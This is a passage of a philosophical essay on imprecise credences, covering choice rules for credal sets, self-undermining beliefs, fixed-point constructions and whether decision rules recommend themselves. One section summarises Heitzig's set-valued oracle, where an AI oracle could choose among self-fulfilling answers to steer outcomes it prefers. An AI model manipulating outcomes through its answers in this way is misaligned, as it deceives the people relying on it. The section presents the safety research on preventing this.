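| b | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the credal set is {0.3, 0.7}, b is best at 0.3 and a is best at 0.7, so E-admissibility rejects c. If the set is [0.3, 0.7], it also contains 0.5, where c is best, so E-admissibility permits all three options. Maximality permits all three under both sets, because a does worse than c at 0.3 and b does worse than c at 0.7. Γ-maximin requires c under both.

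Adding averages never changes a comparison between two options, and maximality depends only on such comparisons, but it can add a function on which c is best. Allowing the agent to randomise doesn't remove the difference. Randomising made the two rules agree in the earlier example with a sure 0.45, but that result relied on a convex credal set. No mixture of a and b has an expected utility above 0.6 on both functions in {0.3, 0.7}, so c stays maximal, but it isn't best on either function.

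Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, prove that E-admissibility separates any two different credal sets, convex or not. For every probability function, they construct a menu that reveals whether the function is in the set. To test for a credence of 0.4 in H, for example, offer the agent three options:

- a bet that pays 1 if H is true and nothing otherwise
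- a bet that pays 2/3 if H is false and nothing otherwise
- a sure payment of 0.4

At a credence of exactly 0.4, the bet on H, the bet against H and the sure payment all have an expected utility of 0.4. At any higher credence the bet on H is worth more than 0.4, and at any lower credence the bet against H is. The sure payment is therefore permissible if and only if 0.4 is in the credal set. If two credal sets differ, some probability function belongs to one but not the other, and the menu for that function includes an option that only one of the sets permits. Under E-admissibility, each credal set is therefore the only member of its equivalence class.

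Levi wouldn't have accepted {0.3, 0.7} as a credal set. De Bock and de Cooman (2021), in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, note that he argued for E-admissibility only for convex sets. *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* uses the name "convex Bayesianism" for the more general view that an agent should always replace a set of probabilities with its convex hull.

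Even two convex sets of probability functions can call for different choices under E-admissibility but the same choices under maximality. Schervish and colleagues describe two convex sets over three states that differ only in whether they include one boundary function, which assigns the states probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. In their example, three options have the same expected utility under this function, and one of them is not best under any other function in either set. E-admissibility permits that option only if the set includes the boundary function, but maximality permits it for both sets.

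### What the hull leaves out

The extra distinctions can matter, even if a rule with larger classes would leave the agent less to decide. Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example in which two medical experts disagree about how likely it is that a patient has an allergy, and also about how likely it is to be sunny. The first gives the allergy a probability of 0.4 and sunshine 0.2, while the second gives them 0.6 and 0.8. Both are sure that the allergy and the weather are independent.

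Treatment T1 has utility 1 if the patient isn't allergic and 0 otherwise, and treatment T2 has the reverse utilities. The third option, T3, is to pay a fee of 0.01 and let the weather decide, giving T1 if it is cloudy and T2 if it is sunny.

| Option | First expert | Second expert | Equal average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| T2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| T3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

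Neither expert thinks T3 is best. If the credal set contains just their two probability functions, E-admissibility rules out T3, which seems right because both experts consider the weather irrelevant. But as before, averaging the two functions introduces a correlation that neither expert believes in, and T3 is best under the averaged function. E-admissibility therefore permits T3 if the agent adopts the hull. Maximality permits T3 with or without the averages, and Γ-maximin requires it, since its worst case is 0.55 and the others' is 0.40.

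De Bock and de Cooman explain why no rule based on pairwise comparisons can capture the experts' shared judgement. Rejecting T3 here means holding that either T1 or T2 is better than T3, without saying which. A list of pairwise preferences can't express this "or", because every preference on the list has to hold. They generalize the example into a requirement that an agent should never pay anything to have an irrelevant event determine which of two bets it takes. They find that this requirement has very strong consequences and suggest that it could be used to argue for E-admissibility.

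The example is less decisive if the agent thinks one of the experts is right but is unsure which. Sunshine would then be evidence for the second expert, who expected it, and so for the allergy, so it would make sense to pay 0.01 to find out about the weather. Whether the agent should add the averages seems to depend on what its credal set is for. The averages belong in the set if the agent is trying to work out whom to believe, but if the set records only what the two experts agree on, adding them loses some of that agreement.

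### The proposal and its limits

The equivalence-class proposal groups credal sets for which a rule permits the same choices, and defines the rule on these classes instead of on individual sets. If reflection moves the agent from one set to another in the same class, the permitted choices stay the same. The agent then only has to work out which class its credal set is in.

This follows directly from the definition of choice-equivalence. Its usefulness depends on how much of an agent's reflection moves it only between sets in the same class. An agent that follows maximality or Γ-maximin doesn't need to decide whether to include the values between 0.3 and 0.7, but one that follows E-admissibility does. If an agent accepts only convex sets that include their boundaries, each class contains only one set under all three rules.

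The proposal doesn't help with the most obvious source of arbitrariness, which is where the range should begin and end. Suppose an agent with the range [0.3, 0.7] reconsiders and raises the lower endpoint to 0.32. It has a choice between a and a sure payment of 0.31. Before the change, Γ-maximin required the sure payment, while maximality and E-admissibility allowed either option. After the change, all three rules require a. Any change in the endpoints, however small, puts the agent in a different class under all three rules. Carr's worry about why the set has these boundaries and not others is therefore as pressing as before.

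Reflection can also lead the agent to doubt its rule. The classes don't help with this, because each rule has its own. An agent that moves from maximality to E-admissibility may find that a question it had safely ignored now affects its choices. It could try to avoid this by grouping only sets that are choice-equivalent under every rule it takes seriously, but if E-admissibility is one of those rules, no two different sets will be in the same group.

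Belief states in the same class permit the same options, but the agent's choice among those options can still change. Under maximality, an agent with the range [0.3, 0.7] may take the sure 0.6 today and option a tomorrow without any change in its beliefs. If stability means that reflection shouldn't lead an agent to act differently, staying in the same class isn't enough.

Two sets with the same hull still have the same hull after the agent conditionalises on new evidence, provided that every function gives the evidence a positive probability. In the earlier test for H, a positive result moves the ends of the range to about 0.63 and 0.90, with or without the values in between. An agent that follows Γ-maximin or maximality can therefore ignore the values in between, both before and after it learns the evidence.

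Under some rules, belief states that are choice-equivalent before learning can stop being so afterward. Under the Hurwicz rule with λ = 1/2, the range [0.3, 0.7] and an exact credence of 0.5 are choice-equivalent before the test, even for bets that also depend on its result. After a positive result, the exact credence becomes 0.8, but the midpoint of the new range is only about 0.77. Given a choice between a bet that pays 1 if H is true and a sure payment of 0.78, an agent that began with the exact credence would take the bet, and one that began with the range would take the sure payment. Choice-equivalence can also be lost under any rule if the class of decisions is too narrow. The two agents who disagreed about the reliability of a test made the same bets on H beforehand, but after a positive result one has a credence of 0.8 in H and the other still has 0.5.

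### Looser ways of grouping

Small changes in the endpoints are the main problem, but grouping belief states that are merely close doesn't sort them into classes, because closeness isn't transitive. If an agent treats two credences as too close to tell apart when they differ by less than 0.05, it can't tell 0.50 from 0.54, or 0.54 from 0.58, but it can tell 0.50 from 0.58. Putting any two credences in the same class if a chain of such small steps connects them would put every credence from 0 to 1 in one class.

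Rounding gives proper classes. The agent could treat credences from 0.45 up to 0.55 as one class, and those from 0.55 up to 0.65 as the next. But then a tiny change in credence, from 0.549 to 0.551, moves the agent from one class to another. The boundaries between the classes would also be at least as arbitrary as those of the original credal set.

Grouping things whenever the agent prefers neither to the other also fails, for the same reason. This is easiest to see with options. Let the credence in H again range over [0.3, 0.7], and let a⁺ be option a with 0.01 added to its payoff whether or not H is true.

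| Option | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| a⁺ | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Sure payment | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Under maximality, the agent has no preference between a and the sure payment, or between the sure payment and a⁺, because in each pair each option is better on some functions in the set. If having no preference were transitive, the agent would have no preference between a and a⁺. But a⁺ is better than a by 0.01 on every function in the set, so maximality rules out choosing a whenever a⁺ is available.

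Grouping options by chains of no preference would be even worse. The agent has no preference between a and a sure 0.31, or between a and a sure 0.69. This grouping would therefore put a sure 0.31 in the same class as a sure 0.69, though no agent should be neutral between them.

The problem arises because the agent is undecided between these options, not indifferent, a distinction Mark Kaplan stresses in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Indifference is transitive, since if options A and B have the same expected utility on every function in the set, and so do B and C, then so do A and C. Being undecided isn't transitive. The same problem would arise for belief states. An agent that finds neither of two credal sets better supported by its evidence may be undecided between them, and it can't build equivalence classes from a relation that isn't transitive.

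The agent could instead decide directly which belief states to group, such as all the credal sets that further reflection might lead it to. It then needs a rule for the whole group. Permitting only the options that every set permits won't work, because there may be none. For example, suppose the agent must choose between a and b, and one set contains only a credence of 0.3 in H while another contains only 0.7. The first set permits only b, and the second permits only a.

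The natural alternative is to permit whatever at least one set in the group permits. Under E-admissibility, an option is then permissible for the group if it is best on some function in some set in the group. These are the same options that E-admissibility permits for the union of the sets. Grouping [0.3, 0.5] with [0.4, 0.7], for example, has the same effect as adopting [0.3, 0.7]. An agent whose range was [0.3, 0.5] had to take a sure 0.6 over a, but an agent using the group may take either.

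As the agent groups more belief states together, reflection can disturb its choices less, but its rule also guides them less. If every possible credal set were in one group, the rule would never change, whatever the agent came to believe, but it would also permit a bet against H at even odds after a thousand positive tests. Bradley compares a rule that only weeds out bad options to a vegetarian who rejects all the meat dishes on a menu. With larger groups, the rule excludes fewer options, and the agent has to choose among the rest without its guidance.

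## Cases where a set of probabilities is stable and no single one is

An agent that settles on a credence of 0.6 for no good reason can usually keep it through any amount of reflection, so imprecise credences add no stability in the cases discussed so far. They can add stability when the truth of H depends on what the agent believes about H. In some of these cases, adopting any precise credence gives the agent evidence against that credence, but adopting a set of credences doesn't give it evidence against the set.

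### A chance that depends on the credence

Suppose H has a chance of 0.9 if the agent's credence in H is below 0.5, and a chance of 0.1 otherwise. The agent knows this and knows its own credence. If its credence is 0.3, it can work out that the chance is 0.9 and should raise its credence to match. But at a credence of 0.9 the chance drops to 0.1, and at a credence of 0.1 it rises back to 0.9. Since these are the only two possible chances, no single credence matches the chance it produces.

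Now suppose the agent's credal set is {0.1, 0.9}, and the agent reflects by replacing each member with the chance that member would produce. Then 0.1 becomes 0.9 and 0.9 becomes 0.1, so the set stays the same. No other set is stable in this way. Every member of a stable set must be a chance that some credence produces, so it must be 0.1 or 0.9. The only other candidates are therefore {0.1} and {0.9}, and each turns into the other.

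The values between 0.1 and 0.9 don't belong in the set. Reflecting in this way on the interval [0.1, 0.9] returns only the two endpoints, because no credence produces a chance of, say, 0.5. Someone who accepts only convex sets, as Levi did, could take the convex hull after each round of reflection, which would make the interval stable. As with {0.3, 0.7} and its hull earlier, the choice between {0.1, 0.9} and the interval affects what the agent may do under E-admissibility, but not under Γ-maximin or maximality.

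In *Indeterminate Truth and Credences*, Campbell-Moore gives everyday examples. A traveller knows that if her credence that she'll remember her passport is at least 0.5, she will get on with other things and forget it, and that otherwise she will worry about it and remember it. Her stable set is {0, 1}. The same can happen when a belief is evidence about the outcome but doesn't cause it. A terrible navigator may know that if he is at least 50% confident that his hotel is to the left, it is to the right, and that otherwise it is to the left.

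A golfer thinks there is a 1% chance that her next shot works like the passport, and a 99% chance that it is an ordinary shot with an even chance of success. If her credence in success is 0.5 or more, she should lower it to 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. If it is below 0.5, she should raise it to 0.01 + 0.495 = 0.505. Her stable set is {0.495, 0.505}, so if she only slightly suspects that her confidence will backfire, her credences need to be only slightly imprecise.

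### Caie's argument against coherence

In 2013, Michael Caie drew a different lesson from such cases, arguing that a rational agent's credences sometimes don't form a probability function. In his argument, as set out in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (Bowen 2021), an agent called Hiro stipulates that a sentence S means that his own credence in S is below 0.5. Caie assumes that Hiro is aware of his own credences, so that if his credence in S is below 0.5, he is more than 50% confident that it is below 0.5, and if it is 0.5 or higher, he is more than 50% confident of that.

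Suppose S is the claim that Hiro's credence in S is below 0.5. If his credence in S is below 0.5, then he is more than 50% confident that it is, so his credence in S is above 0.5, which is a contradiction. His credence in S must therefore be at least 0.5. He is then more than 50% confident that it is at least 0.5, which is the negation of S. His credences in S and not-S thus add up to more than 1, although probability theory requires them to add up to exactly 1. Caie gives up this requirement because he finds it implausible that rationality could require someone to have poor access to their own beliefs.

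Caie also argues that Hiro's most accurate credences are incoherent. Suppose inaccuracy is squared error. A credence of 0.5 in S makes S false, so if Hiro also has a credence of 1 in not-S, his total error is 0.25, all of it from S. Any lower credence in S makes S true and gives a larger error. His most accurate coherent credences are 0.5 in both S and not-S, which give a total error of 0.5.

These incoherent credences aren't stable, because Hiro can work out that S is false and yet has a credence of 0.5 in it. Under the argument from accuracy, an agent also gets credit for what its beliefs bring about, and Bowen uses an example from Hilary Greaves to show that this can favour a belief hardly anyone would call rational. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out to play with a chance of 1 − x/2, where x is her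 credence that there is a child in front of her. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out, and her expected total error is at least 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten come out, she can predict this perfectly, and her total error is only 1.

Bowen objects that Caie treats Hiro's credence as a single number. Hiro could instead suspend judgement, which Bowen represents with a credal set with members on both sides of 0.5. Caie's derivation then doesn't apply, and every function in the set is still coherent. In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015), Campbell-Moore avoids the contradiction by using a truth predicate to restate the assumption that agents are aware of their own credences. On this approach, too, some sentences have only a range of probabilities.

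### Fixed points from theories of truth

Campbell-Moore's later method builds on Saul Kripke's work on paradoxical sentences. Logicians who follow Kripke let the truth of such sentences be indeterminate, and look for a fixed point, which is an assignment of truth values that stays the same when they use it to re-evaluate every sentence. Campbell-Moore looks for credal sets that are fixed points, meaning that the set stays the same when she revises each credence function in it separately, as in the example of {0.1, 0.9}.

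Sometimes no set of probabilities is stable either. Suppose an agent knows that it is always overconfident about a certain kind of question, but also that a credence of 0 would be wrong. Campbell-Moore makes the case exact by supposing that the agent should replace a credence of 0 with 1, and any other credence with half of it. After one round of reflection, every credence in the set is above 0. After two rounds none is higher than 1/2, after three none is higher than 1/4, and so on. If reflection left a set unchanged, its members would have to be above 0 but below all of these limits, which is impossible.

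Her solution is to add limits. The credences 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on get closer and closer to 0, so she lets the set include 0 as well. Revising every member of {0, 1, 1/2, 1/4, …} gives {1, 1/2, 1/4, …}, and adding the limit brings back the 0. In general, she counts a credal set as non-undermining if it meets two conditions:

- Revising any member gives a credence that is also in the set.
- Every member is either the result of revising some member or a limit of such results.

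She proves that at least one non-empty set always meets both conditions, no matter how the agent should revise its credences. The proof starts with the set of all possible credences, then repeatedly revises the set and adds its limits. Each resulting set is non-empty and lies inside the one before it. Because credences lie between 0 and 1, these sets always have some member in common, and the process ends in a non-empty set that no longer changes.

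Under this guarantee, the overconfident agent's set must include 0 as the limit of its other credences, even though the agent knows that a credence of 0 would be wrong. Campbell-Moore would prefer a set that is stable without added limits, when such a set exists.

### Continuous cases

In all these cases, the credence the agent should move to jumps at some point. If the chance of H instead varies continuously with the agent's credence, at least one credence equals the chance it produces. The chance can't be below a credence of 0 or above a credence of 1, so the two must be equal at some credence from 0 to 1.

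For example, suppose the chance of H falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 as the agent's credence in H rises from 0.49 to 0.51. When the credence is 0.5, the chance is also 0.5, so an agent with precise credences can adopt 0.5. Most real cases are probably like this, because whatever responds to someone's confidence, such as their nerves or an employer's impression of them, is unlikely to distinguish reliably between 0.4999 and 0.5. Sharp jumps are more plausible for sentences like Hiro's, where the threshold is part of the meaning.

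Still, the stable credence may be hard to keep. An agent whose credence is slightly off, at 0.501, will work out that the chance is 0.46. At a credence of 0.46 the chance is 0.9, and from there the agent swings back and forth between 0.1 and 0.9. Smoothing out the jump adds a stable credence but leaves the set {0.1, 0.9} stable too.

More answers are stable in another of Greaves's examples. Alice's boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence, and her chance of promotion is 1 minus her credence that she will get it. The only stable precise credence is 0.5, but every set that is symmetrical around 0.5 is also stable, including {0.2, 0.8}. If a climber's chance of leaping across a chasm equals his credence that he will make it, every credence and every set is stable, so requiring stability doesn't narrow down what he should believe.

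### Heitzig's set-valued oracle

If several beliefs would each come true once adopted, choosing a belief also means choosing an outcome. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, treats this as a safety problem for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle with several self-fulfilling answers could pick the one that leads to an outcome it prefers. Heitzig wants to remove this choice but not the oracle's influence, since people consult an oracle to act on its answer.

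In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. If the oracle announces 0.1, the chance of success becomes 0.1, and if it announces 0.9, the chance becomes 0.9. An announcement of 0.8 would also come true, but it is unstable, because the reactions to a slightly different number would lead away from 0.8 towards 0.1 or 0.9. In 1954 the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, used continuity to prove that a public prediction can come true even when people react to it, but the founder's problem is that three different predictions would.

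Heitzig's oracle announces a set of probabilities instead. Let f(C) be the chance of success after the oracle announces the set C. The obvious requirement, that f(C) be in C, is too weak because the set [0, 1] always meets it and gives the founder no information. The oracle can't just announce the smallest set that meets it, because {0.1} and {0.9} both do and neither contains the other, so the oracle would have to choose between them. The requirement also doesn't cover what happens if the founder hears a set and then acts on only part of it.

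Heitzig therefore defines a stricter requirement. A set C is strongly self-consistent if:

C = the set of all values f(C′), where C′ is a subset of C

The founder may narrow the answer down to any subset of C, and the resulting chance will still be in C. She could bring about every chance in C this way. The subsets include C itself and the empty set ∅, and f(∅) is the baseline chance of success if the oracle gives no answer.

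To find such a set, let F(C) be the set of all values f(C′) for subsets C′ of C. The strongly self-consistent sets are the fixed points of F. Adding members to C never removes any from F(C), because every subset of the original C is still a subset of the larger one. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, F therefore has a least fixed point, which is contained in all the others. The oracle announces this set, so it doesn't have to choose among fixed points.

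We can build the least fixed point by applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set. The first application gives a set containing only the baseline. The second adds the chance that results from announcing the baseline, and we continue until nothing new appears, sometimes adding limits as Campbell-Moore does. If the answer doesn't influence the outcome, f has the same value for every set, so the process stops after one step and the oracle announces a single number.

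The result depends heavily on the baseline. For the startup example with a baseline of 0.4, Heitzig finds that the least fixed point contains the values from 0.10 to about 0.26 and some isolated points up to 0.40. It includes 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because the reactions lead down from 0.4 to 0.1. The pattern is clearer if the oracle may announce only intervals. Heitzig assumes that announcing a higher number never lowers the chance, and that announcing an interval never pushes the chance outside the range that its members would produce individually. The answer is then the interval between the baseline and the self-fulfilling value that repeated reactions lead to. This interval is [0.1, 0.79] for a baseline of 0.79 but [0.81, 0.9] for a baseline of 0.81, so a small error in estimating the baseline could change the answer from pessimistic to optimistic.

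Heitzig also describes a variant that starts from the baseline and all the self-fulfilling numbers, which gives [0.1, 0.9] in the startup example. Heitzig leaves open which version is better. That may not matter much for an oracle, whose designers can choose in advance, but it's a bigger problem for an agent reflecting on its own beliefs, which has to choose for itself.

### When the starting point doesn't matter

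In *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025) identify conditions under which the starting point matters less. They study updates on closed, convex credal sets in general, not just updates for self-fulfilling beliefs. They assume that adding probability functions to a set never removes any from the result, and that small changes to the set have only small effects. Such an update has a least and a greatest fixed point between any two sets that bound it. Repeating the update from the smaller bound leads to the least fixed point, and repeating it from the larger bound leads to the greatest. For a class of processes that steadily bring probability functions closer together, they prove that the update leaves exactly one credal set unchanged and that every initial set converges to it.

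The tightrope walker from earlier, whose chance of getting across is 0.4 plus half her credence, is an example of such convergence. If she starts with the range [0, 1], reflection takes her to [0.4, 0.9], then to [0.6, 0.85], and eventually to 0.8. But any precise credence would also have led her to 0.8, so she doesn't need a set. The startup is different because reactions push credences near 0.8 apart. The original case with the jump at 0.5 doesn't meet the continuity condition either.

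### When the chance depends on the whole set

Revising the members of a set one at a time has a more basic problem. An agent with the set {0.1, 0.9} has no exact credence in H, so it isn't obvious what the chance of H should be. An indeterminate chance may be plausible for a sentence like Hiro's, but the traveller will either have her passport at the airport or not. Anything in the world that responds to an agent's state of mind will respond in some way to a credal set.

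Suppose that H has a chance of 0.9 if every function in the agent's set gives it less than 0.5, and a chance of 0.1 otherwise. An agent with the set {0.1, 0.9} can work out that the chance is 0.1. If it adopts {0.1}, the chance becomes 0.9. No credal set avoids this problem, because the agent can always work out whether the chance is 0.1 or 0.9 and so has a reason to adopt that number alone, but neither number is stable.

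Bowen discusses the same problem for a sentence that is true if and only if every function in the agent's credal set gives it less than 0.5. She proposes that it should be indeterminate which credal set the agent has, and represents this with a set of credal sets. One can then construct a new sentence about the set of sets, which requires a further level, and so on without end. Bowen accepts this, granting that real people could hardly have such complicated beliefs, but she thinks it is enough if an ideal agent could. Still, no belief state at any one level is stable for all such sentences.

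Heitzig's definition already allows for reactions to the whole set, and {0.1, 0.9} is strongly self-consistent in this case if the baseline is also 0.1. The empty set gives 0.1, {0.1} gives 0.9, and {0.9} and {0.1, 0.9} both give 0.1, so the resulting chances are exactly the members of the set. But this kind of stability is weaker, because it only ensures that the chance stays within the set whichever subset the agent acts on. The agent still has a reason to change its beliefs, since it knows the chance is 0.1.

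### Choosing with a stable set

An agent with a stable set still needs a choice rule, and the rules disagree as much as before. If an agent with the set {0.1, 0.9} is offered a bet on H, a bet against H or a sure 0.45, the options it may take depend on whether it uses Γ-maximin, E-admissibility or maximality, just as they did with the range [0.3, 0.7]. The choice of rule matters less for the golfer, because her set is so narrow. All three rules require her to pay 49p for a £1 bet on her shot and to refuse to pay 51p.

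Actions can undermine themselves too, and Campbell-Moore suggests applying her method to a puzzle called Death in Damascus. A man believes that Death has predicted which city he will go to, Damascus or Aleppo, and is waiting there. Whichever city he chooses, he has reason to go to the other. The set containing both cities is stable in the same way as {0.1, 0.9}, but he can travel to only one of them.

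## Whether rules for imprecise beliefs recommend themselves

Maximising expected utility with a single probability function always recommends itself. The results for credal sets are less settled, because they depend on what the agent does when its rule permits several options.

### Why expected utility passes

To compare picking strategies, which specify an option for every decision that might come up, the agent needs a probability function p for the states of the world and another, μ, for the decisions. Suppose the two are independent, so that learning which decision it faces tells the agent nothing about the state. If s(D) is the option that strategy s picks in decision D, the expected utility of the strategy is:

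EU(s) = the sum, over all decisions D, of μ(D) × EU(s(D), p)

A strategy that maximises expected utility in every decision makes every term in this sum as large as possible. Since the weights μ(D) are the same for all strategies, no strategy has a higher total. A strategy with some probability of picking a worse option has a lower total. The agent may therefore use any strategy that is certain to maximise expected utility, and no others.

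Pettigrew and colleagues extend the proof to cases where facing a decision is itself evidence, such as when a bookmaker offers a bet only if he knows something. In these cases, the agent has to conditionalise on having received the offer before choosing.

The proof relies on using the same function p to evaluate every option and the strategy as a whole. Rules for credal sets can allow different functions for different options, so choices that seem right individually can together form a bad strategy.

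### How Γ-maximin fails

Pettigrew and colleagues show this with a famous example from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball. The agent will face one of two decisions, each with probability 1/2:

| Decision | Option | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bet on red | £10 | £0 | £0 | £3.33 |
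| 1 | Bet on black | £1 | £11 | £1 | £1.00 |
| 2 | Bet on red or yellow | £11 | £1 | £11 | £4.33 |
| 2 | Bet on black or yellow | £0 | £10 | £10 | £6.67 |

Γ-maximin requires the bet on red in decision 1 and the bet on black or yellow in decision 2, which is also how many people choose. Whatever the colour of the ball, this strategy is worth an average of £5 over the two decisions, while the opposite strategy is worth £6. Applied to the choice between strategies, Γ-maximin therefore forbids the only one that follows it in both decisions, so it is strongly self-undermining in this case.

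The earlier options a, b and c show where the conflict comes from. Let the credence in H range over [0.3, 0.7], and suppose the agent is equally likely to face a choice between a and c or between b and c. Γ-maximin requires the sure 0.45 each time, because the lowest expected utility of a is 0.3, on the function that gives H 0.3, and the lowest expected utility of b is also 0.3, on the function that gives H 0.7. But if p is the probability a function gives H, the strategy of taking a or b, whichever is available, has an expected utility of 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 on every function because any change in p that makes one bet worse makes the other better by the same amount.

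### Objections to the test

The main argument against self-undermining rules is that using a correct rule can't be irrational. Pettigrew and colleagues add that these rules give conflicting advice. Someone who follows Γ-maximin would tell a broker to take a or b, but would take c when choosing in person. Binding oneself in advance can make sense, as it did for Ulysses, who knew the Sirens would change what he wanted. But someone following Γ-maximin here expects no such change, and nobody is predicting their choices or paying them to reason differently.

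An ordinary decision can have exactly the same structure as a choice between strategies. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a ticket pays like a or like b, and the alternative is a sure 0.45. Γ-maximin requires choosing the ticket. A defender who replies that choice rules are for ordinary decisions and not for choosing strategies would have to explain why a different choice is right when the options are strategies with the same probabilities and utilities.

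The agent could also change its beliefs when it learns which decision it faces. To carry out its plan of taking a, an agent using Γ-maximin would have to raise the bottom of its range from 0.3 to at least 0.45 when it learned that a was available, even though a's availability is no evidence about H. Pettigrew and colleagues discuss the same move for risk-sensitive rules and call it "a significant bullet to bite".

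A more serious objection is that these examples use carefully chosen decisions and probabilities. A rule might still recommend itself in the situations an agent actually expects. Suppose the agent expects only a chance to buy a £1 bet on H, at a price equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1. Γ-maximin then does recommend itself. An agent who follows it buys the bet below 30p, just as an agent with an exact credence of 0.3 would, and no other strategy has a better worst case.

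But Γ-maximin fails again if the bet is equally likely to be on H or against it. It now buys either bet below 30p, which gives an expected gain of 10.5p on every probability function in the credal set. Buying either bet below 50p gives 12.5p on every function. Pettigrew and colleagues prove a more general result for agents with exact credences about which decision they will face. Suppose that, for each probability function, the agent is certain it won't face a tie in expected utility. Then Γ-maximin permits only strategies whose choices all maximize expected utility on some single function in the credal set. The choices Γ-maximin itself makes in those decisions often don't fit any single function.

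So the failure isn't confined to contrived cases, but a defender of Γ-maximin can still resist the conclusion. Before the agent knows which bet it will get, a and b hedge each other. Once it knows, neither bet hedges the other, and an agent that wants protection from the worst case may reasonably prefer the sure payment. The dispute is then about whether an agent may abandon a plan on learning which part of it applies.

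### Early results with random picking

Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility often permit several options, so testing them takes some assumption about which one the agent would pick. *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities*, from 2022, assumes that it picks at random. The post's agent has a credence in one of two states that ranges over [0.3, 0.4], and expects a choice between three options whose payoffs are equally likely to be any whole numbers up to some maximum. According to the post, every rule it tests would have the agent maximise expected utility with a credence of 0.35 instead. (The Hurwicz rule with λ = 1/2 must be an exception, because with only two states it already makes the same choices as a credence of 0.35.)

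Pettigrew reached similar results in his 2023 draft for choices between two options with payoffs from 0 to 1. Of the rules he tested, only the midpoint rule recommended itself for every range of credences. For example, Γ-maximin failed to do so for the range [0.1, 0.3], and interval dominance failed for [0.1, 0.9]. In a test with three options and the range [0.3, 0.6], maximality favoured E-admissibility over itself, and both rules favoured the midpoint rule over themselves.

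Interval dominance forbids little, but it can forbid its own use because picking at random among the options it permits wastes money. Suppose the agent with the range [0.3, 0.7] is offered a bet on H at a price between £0 and £1. E-admissibility requires it to buy below 30p and refuse above 70p, but permits either in between. If the agent tosses a coin whenever the price is in between, it is as likely to buy at 65p as at 35p. Its expected gain is then 2p lower, on every probability function in its set, than if it bought whenever the price was below 50p.

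A strict rule can also recommend itself for uninteresting reasons. Maximin, a rule for agents without probabilities, picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Pettigrew finds that it recommends itself, but only because every strategy has the same worst outcome, facing a decision where every option yields nothing. The midpoint rule's success is more informative, but it doesn't help defenders of imprecise credences much, because the rule succeeds by making an agent act as if it had a precise credence.

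### Buying and selling tickets

Pettigrew and colleagues (2025) test picking strategies one at a time, without first assuming that the agent picks at random. This makes a large difference for E-admissibility and maximality.

Suppose the agent's credence in H ranges over [0.3, 0.7]. A dealer will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent may buy a ticket for 0.6 that pays 1 if H is true. If it lands tails, the agent may sell the dealer such a ticket for 0.4. Buying has an expected utility of p − 0.6 and selling has one of 0.4 − p, so each ranges from −0.3 to 0.1. E-admissibility and maximality both permit the agent to accept or refuse either trade. The strategies have these expected utilities before the toss:

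| Strategy | If p(H) = 0.3 | If p(H) = 0.5 | If p(H) = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy if possible, but never sell | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sell if possible, but never buy | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Refuse both trades | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept either trade | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Accept either trade with probability 1/2 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Always accepting loses 0.1 on average, whatever the probability of H, and accepting with probability 1/2 loses 0.05. Refusing both trades is better on every probability function, so both rules forbid these two strategies, even though the rules permit every individual choice the strategies make. Both rules permit the other three strategies. Buying but never selling is best if the probability of H is at least 0.6, selling but never buying is best if it is at most 0.4, and refusing both is best in between.

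E-admissibility and maximality are therefore only weakly self-undermining here. (Γ-maximin requires the agent to refuse both trades, and permits that strategy too, so this example isn't a problem for it.)

Pettigrew and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally for E-admissibility. Suppose every function in the agent's set treats the state of the world as independent of which decision the agent will face. Then E-admissibility permits a strategy exactly when, for some single function in the set, the strategy is certain to pick an option that is best by that function. The agent may take any E-admissible option in a single decision, but its picks across possible decisions must be best by the same function. Pettigrew and colleagues call this "modal coordination" because it links decisions that could arise, not decisions that follow one another. In the ticket example, the agent will get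 only one of the two offers.

Maximality is more lenient, since it forbids a strategy only if a single alternative is better on every function. Suppose the coin is biased, and the agent is at least 75% confident that it will get the chance to buy. Accepting either trade is then at least as good as refusing both if the probability of H is 0.7, and it does better than each of the other two strategies on some function. Maximality therefore permits the agent to accept either trade, at least if it can't plan to randomise. E-admissibility still forbids this, because no single function favours both trades.

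If the agent can plan to randomise, maximality becomes stricter again. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the agent will be offered the chance to buy. On every function, buying with probability 8/9 and never selling has an expected value 0.02 higher than accepting whichever trade is offered. For agents that can't randomise, Pettigrew and colleagues still find that maximality permits only strategies that match a single function, provided the agent has an exact credence about which decision it will face and is certain there will be no ties. An agent whose credences about future decisions are also imprecise has more freedom. But it could lose that freedom by learning more about which decisions to expect, which is an odd reason for a strategy to become irrational.

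### What to do with several permitted options

Tossing a coin to choose between two permissible options is a mistake in the ticket example, and E-admissibility can forbid it even when the agent knows which decision it faces. Suppose the agent's credal set contains only 0.3 and 0.7, and it must choose between bets a and b. It may take either bet, but it may not toss a coin, because the coin has an expected value of 0.5 on both functions, while on each function one of the bets has 0.7. If the set also contains 0.5, the coin is as good as either bet on that function, and E-admissibility permits it.

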